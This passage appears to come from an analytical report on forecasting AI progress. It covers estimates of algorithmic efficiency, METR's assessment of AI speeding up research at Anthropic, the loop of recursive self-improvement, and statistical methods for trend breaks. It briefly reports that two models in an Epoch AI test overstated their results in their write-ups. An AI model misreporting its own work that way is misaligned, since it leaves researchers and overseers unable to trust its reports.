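Most of these estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. In a 2023 study cited in Epoch AI's survey, Davidson and colleagues measured such improvements by the extra training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. Individual techniques usually matched the gain from using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Ho and Berg later estimated that the gain from early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute.

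The ECI provides a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI which implies that ten times as much training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points. At that rate, the 13.3-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to about 7.7 times as much compute, which is not far from Ho and Berg's estimate. The 6.6-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 corresponds to only about 3 times as much.

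None of these figures is a yearly rate. A single tenfold gain happens once, and its effect on the estimated trend depends on how many years the analyst spreads it over. Spread over one year, it looks like tenfold annual progress, but over seven years it is only about 1.4-fold a year. A lasting rate requires a series of such gains, and Epoch AI found too little public data on compute used after pretraining to estimate one. The survey's only yearly figure specifically for this stage is Anthropic's informal guess of threefold, given without reasoning.

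Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so a gain in training efficiency can come with higher running costs. For inference, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on an estimate based on the prices of open models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the estimate is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell about 3.2-fold a year. It is based on a small number of models over a short period.

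It is unclear whether gains from reinforcement learning also grow with scale. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. A model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts to learn from. Forethought thinks the gains probably depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures how they change with compute.

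### How quickly do cheaper models catch up?

The highest estimates are for catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures this with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, it fits a line over time to the training compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

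In the full analysis, the rate was about 2-fold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. The 2-fold figure came from two models released five weeks apart, and the author gave it no weight. A commenter argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. The commenter also argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of training compute, were largely responsible for the result. The author removed both models, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection about those models.

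Other objections are harder to test. Newer models may score well because developers tuned them to the benchmarks or the questions leaked into the training data. Reasoning training also replaces some training compute with inference compute, which the method does not count. Even so, the commenter's own forecast for one score level implied that the required training compute would fall about 13-fold in the following year. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

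Catching up with the best models can be easier than improving on them. Once a strong model exists, other developers know its capabilities are possible and can use its answers to train a smaller model. A fast catch-up rate therefore helps a lot in predicting how soon more developers will have a capability, but less in predicting how soon the best models will gain a new one.

| Estimate | Performance held equal | Fall in compute per year |
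|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, in small runs | 1.6-fold |
| Tadepalli's main source | Score on GPQA Diamond (inference compute) | 3.2-fold |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Index score, by the cheapest model to reach it | 16- to 60-fold |

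A report's message can depend on which of these studies it cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also cites MIRI's analysis and gives 3- to 60-fold.

Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats it as a good sign that three sources put the halving time at six to eight months. But one measured pretraining compute, one inferred efficiency from the price of running models, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These quantities could easily change at different rates.

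### Secrecy and the size of the residual

Data on frontier models have become worse since these studies began. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released after 2024 and that companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning. They found no data on how much inference compute companies use for research. Outside evaluators sometimes see more data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in a November 2026 assessment.

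Progress from better algorithms and data is estimated as the growth that training compute doesn't explain, so missing compute figures make the estimate uncertain. The ECI of the best reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year. If ten times more effective compute adds 15 points, effective compute has grown about 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 1.7. If training compute only doubled each year, they account for a factor of 4.3.

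The same calculation casts some doubt on Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms and data improve efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Tenfold progress and fivefold growth in training compute should together raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, far more than the observed 14. The guess fits the ECI only if training compute has barely grown or the 15-point conversion no longer holds. Cunningham and colleagues say the conversion needs data from after 2024.

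### Which omissions bias a capability trend?

Researchers can measure a trend in ECI scores or time horizons without knowing why models improved. If a company uses a secret training method, the benefit still appears in the model's score. Other missing information does distort the trend, or isn't reflected in it at all.

| What analysts miss | Effect on a capability trend | Effect on estimates of algorithmic progress |
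|---|---|---|
| Better training data | Already included | Counted as better algorithms |
| Compute used after pretraining | Already included | Makes progress look too fast if that compute is growing |
| More inference compute per answer | Included if the tests allow it | Makes training look more efficient |
| Models a company has not released | Missing, so the trend lags behind | Missing |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Makes progress look too fast | Makes progress look too fast |
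| Cheaper models with the same ability | Not visible | Central to catch-up estimates |

Forecasters who extend the whole trend can therefore ignore much of the dispute about algorithms, as long as compute, data and methods keep improving together as they have so far. But to forecast what would happen if one of them sped up or slowed down, they have to know how much each contributes to progress.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year. One believes training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 1.7-fold, while the other believes compute grew twofold and efficiency 4.3-fold. Their forecasts are identical until compute stops growing. The first then expects the ECI to rise by about 3.5 points a year and the second by about 9.5. If part of the efficiency gain came from scale, both forecasts are too high.

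## What happens to a trend when AI speeds up AI research?

AI now speeds up some of the research that improves AI, so past gains in capability can steepen the trend. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. It is unclear whether progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, and improving known methods faster may not help much in finding new ones.

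### A trend that feeds itself

Earlier changes of method altered which inputs developers scaled up, but AI models did little of the research that produced later models. Models now write code and help run experiments, so the capabilities that forecasters extrapolate contribute to their own growth.

The climate has feedbacks too. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes another half degree, an initial 1 °C grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 °C and stops there. In general, the total is the initial warming divided by 1 − f, where f is the extra warming that each degree causes. The total is finite only if f is below 1. Scientists can study each mechanism separately, for example by measuring water vapour from satellites and calculating how much heat it traps.

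AI research has no such set of separately measured mechanisms. In a note published by METR (2026), two people who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* consider the most uncertain link to be the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They also avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research done without people. Better models already contribute to further improvement, so the dispute is about how strong the feedback is.

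### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

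The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each of these models from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This reduces the delay that comes from dating models by their public release. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

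That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Other ways of doing the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

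METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

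### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend but cannot check the argument that AI caused most of its change. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

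METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

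Public information also lagged behind what Anthropic knew. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the report in which the central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

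Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold, which is met when AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress. In early November, the company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

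If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the work of researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimated by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate. Cotra puts the increase at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 times because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
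2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). If only labour grows faster, its speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in discovery, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes ever more labour, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI must be speeding up labour about tenfold.

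The answer depends heavily on how much of past progress came from algorithms. For an overall speed-up of S, algorithms must improve 1 + (S − 1)/a times as fast as before, where a is the share of earlier growth in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale) that came from algorithms. Squaring this gives the speed-up in labour before the third step.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithms supplied two thirds of earlier growth | Half | A quarter |
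|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 times | 16 | 25 | 81 |

The ECI figures discussed earlier are compatible with a share from about a quarter to two thirds. Combined with METR's range for the overall speed-up, this means the labour speed-up could be anywhere from 2 to 81 times. The result also depends on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. If compute matters somewhat more, so that the rate of discovery is labour^0.4 × compute^0.6, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about 16 times the labour instead of 9.

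Cotra pointed out that the tenfold estimate closely matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff. In emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. The match therefore only weakly supports Cotra's assumptions.

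A tenfold speed-up in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in one, which is more than a company would gain from hiring ten times as many people. If a fifth of the old work still takes as long as before, a researcher can do the same work at most five times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. For a tenfold speed-up, at most a tenth of the work can still take as long as before. Researchers can partly get around this limit by doing more of the work that AI speeds up most, but the extra work may be less valuable.

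### Does the loop strengthen itself?

A large speed-up now does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. METR's assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first claim and moderately more confident in the second.

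Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, a higher ECI score increases the amount and quality of research labour. Anthropic's recent experience suggests that a moderate rise in the score can add a lot of labour, so Davidson now considers this stage much stronger than before.

The second stage turns extra labour into total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. If METR is right that progress doubled without faster growth in compute, the strictest view of bottlenecks is wrong, because it holds that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows faster too. A bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Some algorithms might also show their value only in larger training runs. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent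 further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material.

In the third stage, research effort raises the ECI score. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than expected, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came from AI becoming easier to improve. The first and third stages are rival explanations of the same speed-up, so if AI didn't supply much extra labour, ordinary research effort must have become more productive.

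An invented example shows why the strength of each stage matters. Suppose the first 5-point rise in the ECI takes 6 months, each such rise quadruples research labour, and each further rise needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last. With compute fixed, quadrupling labour doubles total effort under Cotra's square-root rule. The second rise then takes 6 × 1.5/2 = 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5, so progress accelerates. If each rise only doubles labour, effort grows 1.41-fold and the second rise takes 6.4 months, so progress slows even though AI still speeds up research.

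In theory, the endless series in the first case adds up to 24 months. Real companies would run into delays before then, since training a new model can itself take months. Forethought names training time and the fixed supply of compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to such an acceleration. It adds that better algorithms might get around both by making experiments and training runs faster.

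Davidson concluded that the evidence for accelerating progress was not overwhelming and that it "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

### Forecasts that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). They put this 5 months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

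They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The table shows the estimate from each of their methods for the superhuman researcher.

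| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if the loop strengthens itself | Sometime in 2027 |
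| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of the speed-up, so an error in either would move several dates at once. All but the last two extend a recent trend without accounting for how further automation would change it.

The last method has another weakness. It forecasts from the few runs of the model that happened to match METR's result, but a result that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure the model was right, and the result had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 42% sure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's failure but reached no strong conclusion.

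METR's estimate could also be too high. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 overall, AI contributed a factor of only about 1.2, which would have surprised fewer people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### A jump, a late arrival or a lasting acceleration

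The acceleration may partly be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most capable family of models, with the same rate of progress before and after. But including the unreleased models in METR's data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

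The trend may have both jumped and steepened. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. METR's fitted line rises by about 29 AECI points a year, up from roughly 15. With a jump, the new rate would be about 25. The two versions would differ by only about 4 points after another year, so new scores will not quickly show which is right. dprkay also warned that the error bars were large enough for the apparent change to be noise.

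In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist questions the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and argues that the ECI trend steepened in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. By this account, each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later. If so, its trend could settle at a new constant slope without any strong feedback.

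This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but conflicts with its guess that AI was the main cause a year later. OpenAI's researchers also use advanced models, so if AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. The high ECI scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 would fit a second acceleration, but they were also within the range expected from the existing trend line for reasoning models, though near the top.

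### Minutes of real work

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but much of research consists of deciding what to do and judging unclear results. Naam argues that data from ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google undermine forecasts based on the easier kind of task. An extrapolation from the ECI to METR's scale gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These gaps are larger than those in Naam's model-by-model comparison, described earlier, because they compare the internal data with the extrapolated frontier.

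Naam also discusses objections. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may have been impossible, which would lower the measured horizon without revealing a weakness in the models. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this because it has not published comparable data. Naam called its redactions irresponsible.

AI models with short time horizons can still speed up research. A researcher can save many hours by giving them hundreds of ten-minute tasks, such as writing a plotting script or fixing a failed run. But someone still has to divide up the project, check the results and decide what to try next. A tenfold gain in labour requires leaving only a tenth of the work at human speed, which Anthropic's models probably could not do if they were similarly limited. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against Cotra's estimate and the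 2027 forecasts than against a modest acceleration.

### Can AI find the next method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested invention more directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results show less about whether they could have invented it.

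This was one task, and most human researchers would also struggle to match a colleague's best idea on demand. Newer models have since overtaken both models that had not seen the method. Still, the result agrees with METR's interviews. METR concluded that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". At Anthropic in 2026, AI mainly helped people do research faster.

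*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause rapid acceleration. Outside the workshop, some observers saw AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Cotra's calculation treats algorithmic progress as one quantity that more labour increases. That is reasonable for a steady supply of small improvements, but it may not hold for larger advances like the Transformer or reasoning models. If AI speeds up only the refinement of known methods, companies will exhaust each method sooner. The trend would steepen and then flatten while they waited for the next method, and a forecaster who extended the steep part would badly overestimate progress.

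AI could also speed up the discovery of new methods without inventing any itself, by letting researchers run more experiments. Suppose each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a major new method. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments in a year has about a 10% chance of finding one that year, and a laboratory that runs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The gain would be smaller if the extra experiments were mostly minor variations on what already works, or if they were too small to reveal a method whose advantage grows with scale.

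Models have already solved open problems in mathematics, so they can produce new ideas. But while a program can check a proof with little compute, the value of a new training method may become clear only after a large and expensive run. More capable models could reduce the number of such runs by choosing better experiments, but the remaining runs would still take compute and time.

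## How should a forecaster extrapolate a trend that may break?

No statistical method can tell a forecaster when a trend will break, so forecasters can only limit the error a break would cause. The main ways to do this are to start each forecast from the latest result, widen the range of possible outcomes quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead, and include the chance of a break in the forecast. In AI, these methods help most with forecasts that look a year or two ahead.

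### When people react to the trend

Economists faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas published what became known as the Lucas critique. As Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains it, policy makers cannot count on a relation estimated from past data to persist once they adopt a policy designed to exploit it. The best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. A simple version is

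unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A line fitted to such years suggests that a government can permanently lower unemployment by a point if it accepts two more points of inflation. But once people expect 4%, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%.

The usual remedy is to model how people will react. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* points out that standard methods change the policy but keep the way people form expectations fixed. It proposes a simulation method that lets expectations respond to the policy, and applies it to two existing models of the US economy.

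AI trends also depend on the people who study them. After the 2022 correction to the scaling law, for example, developers stopped enlarging models so much faster than their training data, so the old trend in model size became a poor guide. Forecasts can affect a trend too, as belief in Moore's law probably did in the chip industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. To predict whether people's reactions will strengthen an AI trend or break it, a forecaster would need to know how companies choose their methods, and companies keep much of that secret.

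### Start from the latest result

In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that economic forecasts fail mainly because the average value or average growth rate of a series shifts away from what the model assumes. After such a shift, a model that pulls its forecasts back towards the old average is wrong in the same direction every time. Other changes, such as in how quickly a series returns to its average, tend to cause errors that partly cancel out.

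Their work favours methods that restart from the latest value. The table shows why, using the earlier example of a line that starts at 10 and rises by 2 points a year. It gives the errors of one-year-ahead forecasts after either a level shift of 2 points in year 6 or a doubling of the slope from year 5.

| Year | Level shift: old line | Level shift: restart from latest value | Slope change: old line | Slope change: restart from latest value |
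|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Neither method predicts the break, so both are wrong in year 6. Restarting takes one year to remove the error caused by a level shift, and it keeps the error caused by a slope change from growing. But it doesn't correct the slope, so a five-year forecast made in year 6 would still be 10 points too low.

Restarting from the latest value also carries any error in that value into every later forecast. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 delays every later milestone by about five months, and starting from 66 hours brings each one forward by about ten. When measurements are this noisy, a forecaster might do better to start between the latest result and the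 fitted line.

### How fast do forecast errors grow?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built the restart into a model of technology costs, called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Fitting a straight line assumes that shocks fade and the series returns to the line. In a random walk, each shock is permanent, so the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

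To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the average yearly change to the latest value. They calculate that average over the past m years, and it depends only on the first and last values, because everything in between cancels out. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front is there because the forecaster must also estimate K, which is hard with few data. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in multiples of one year's typical shock.

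| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

If a typical shock multiplies or divides the result by 1.5, a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of about 6. With 16 yearly changes, the factor falls to about 3.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Each forecast used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast length much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The model matched the data once they allowed for shocks that come in runs, with an unusually good year often followed by another. Doubling the squared error makes the typical errors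 in the table about 1.4 times as large.

The method gives a range of outcomes, not just a single forecast. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, it gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

Some of the 53 cost series contained clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, so the measured errors include their effect. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That is encouraging for anyone extrapolating a trend in AI, but there are three reasons for caution.

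Farmer and Lafond's sample favours predictable progress. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A technology's random deviation from its trend each year was typically about three quarters the size of its yearly improvement. DNA sequencing, the fastest to improve, took about ten months to halve in cost, while METR's time horizon for AI has doubled every seven months or faster. The pattern may not apply to capability as it does to cost, but if it does, AI forecasts need very wide ranges.

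Finally, the formula assumes that the underlying trend stays the same. Farmer and Lafond note that errors can grow much faster if the trend drifts. If the growth rate takes a random step each year, the squared error from those steps grows with roughly the cube of the forecast length.

### Finding a break and choosing a window

Forecasters also have to decide how far back their data should go. Old data may describe a trend that has ended, while a short record contains too few points to average out the noise. Forecasters can look for the last break and use only the data after it.

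In 1998, the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding breaks at unknown dates. In the simplest case, it works like this:

1. Try every break date that leaves enough data on both sides, and fit a separate line to each side.
2. Keep the date that gives the smallest total squared error.
3. Check whether the fit has improved by more than luck would explain. If it has, look for another break.

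The check has to be strict because trying many dates makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. Bai and Perron therefore required stronger evidence than they would have needed to test a single date chosen in advance.

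Their method needs data from after the break. A common rule requires each stretch to contain at least 15% of the record, or nine months of a five-year record with evenly spaced results. The method then can't locate a break in the latest nine months, the period that matters most for a forecast.

Noise makes detection even harder. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) used simulations to test a method for detecting when acceleration itself is increasing. As noise rose from its lowest level to its highest, the method's detection rate fell from 95% to 85% and its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 15%. If one series in ten contained such a change, about 68% of alarms would be correct at the lowest noise level and 39% at the highest.

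Even when a forecaster knows the date of a break, discarding all the data from before it can be a mistake. The table shows the typical error in an estimated growth rate, in doublings per year, when the trend changed one year ago. It assumes random shocks of about one doubling a year and combines the errors from noise and outdated data.

| Data used | Doubling time fell from 7 to 3.6 months | Doubling time fell from 7 to 6 months |
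|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last 2 years | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Last 4 years | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Last 8 years | 1.46 | 0.43 |

Using only the last year of data is best after the large change. After the small change, eight years of mostly outdated data give less than half the error of the last year alone, because averaging out the noise matters more than the change in trend.

Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs. Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they would have if the underlying trend had never changed. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer windows. For METR's time horizon, the change in doubling time looks large enough to favour recent data. But a forecaster doesn't know the true size of the break or the shocks, so a sensible compromise is to average forecasts from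 several windows or give recent results more weight.

### Elevenfold or a hundredfold

Forecasts from METR's trend depend heavily on the period of data used to fit it. Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months gives about 11-fold growth (2^(24/7)), while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 100-fold growth (2^(24/3.6)). In November 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete took a person about a working week. Two years later, the longest such tasks would take a person about 11 working weeks on the slower trend and about two years on the faster one.

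Giving both figures, with the conditions for each, is more useful than averaging the two forecasts, which would hide the disagreement. Growth would be about 33-fold if the fast pace lasted one more year and the slow pace then returned, but a forecaster who thinks one of the two trends will continue throughout should not expect that result.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* forecast in early 2026 that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted. AI reached about that level by November 2026, so the faster forecast was right.

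### How likely is another change of method?

Extrapolating from either doubling time assumes no new break. If major changes of method arrive at random, once every four years on average, the chance of none in t years is e^(−t/4).

| Period | Chance of no major change |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% |
| 2 years | 61% |
| 5 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 8% |

On this assumption, a one-year forecast can reasonably ignore changes of method, but a ten-year forecast almost certainly has to cover at least one.

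The rate of one every four years is a rough guess based on four events in 16 years: the three main changes since about 2010 and the 2022 correction to the scaling law. With so few events, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one every 15 years to one every 19 months, so the chance of none in five years could be from 71% to 4%.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a shift. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new network designs or training methods. It treats reinforcement learning and extra inference compute as part of the current paradigm, so reasoning models would not count. A forecaster who found only one or two such shifts since 2010 would put the chance of none in the next ten years at 29% to 54% instead of 8%.

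The rate at which new methods appear may also change. AI that speeds up experiments could bring them sooner, while a shortage of easy ideas could delay them. Genewein and colleagues add that researchers may recognise a new paradigm only after testing it at large scale, which takes money and engineering work to adapt systems built for the old one.

A trend that breaks may also either speed up or slow down. Capability growth sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, while chip clock speeds levelled off. A single change of method may involve both. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to happen mostly in response to the current approach reaching its limits, in which case progress would slow down before it sped up.

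A rough forecast can combine all this. Start with a doubling time of 3.6 months and a 39% chance of a break within two years. If a break comes, assume it happens after one year and is equally likely to halve or double the doubling time. The two-year forecast is then:

- a 61% chance of about 100-fold growth
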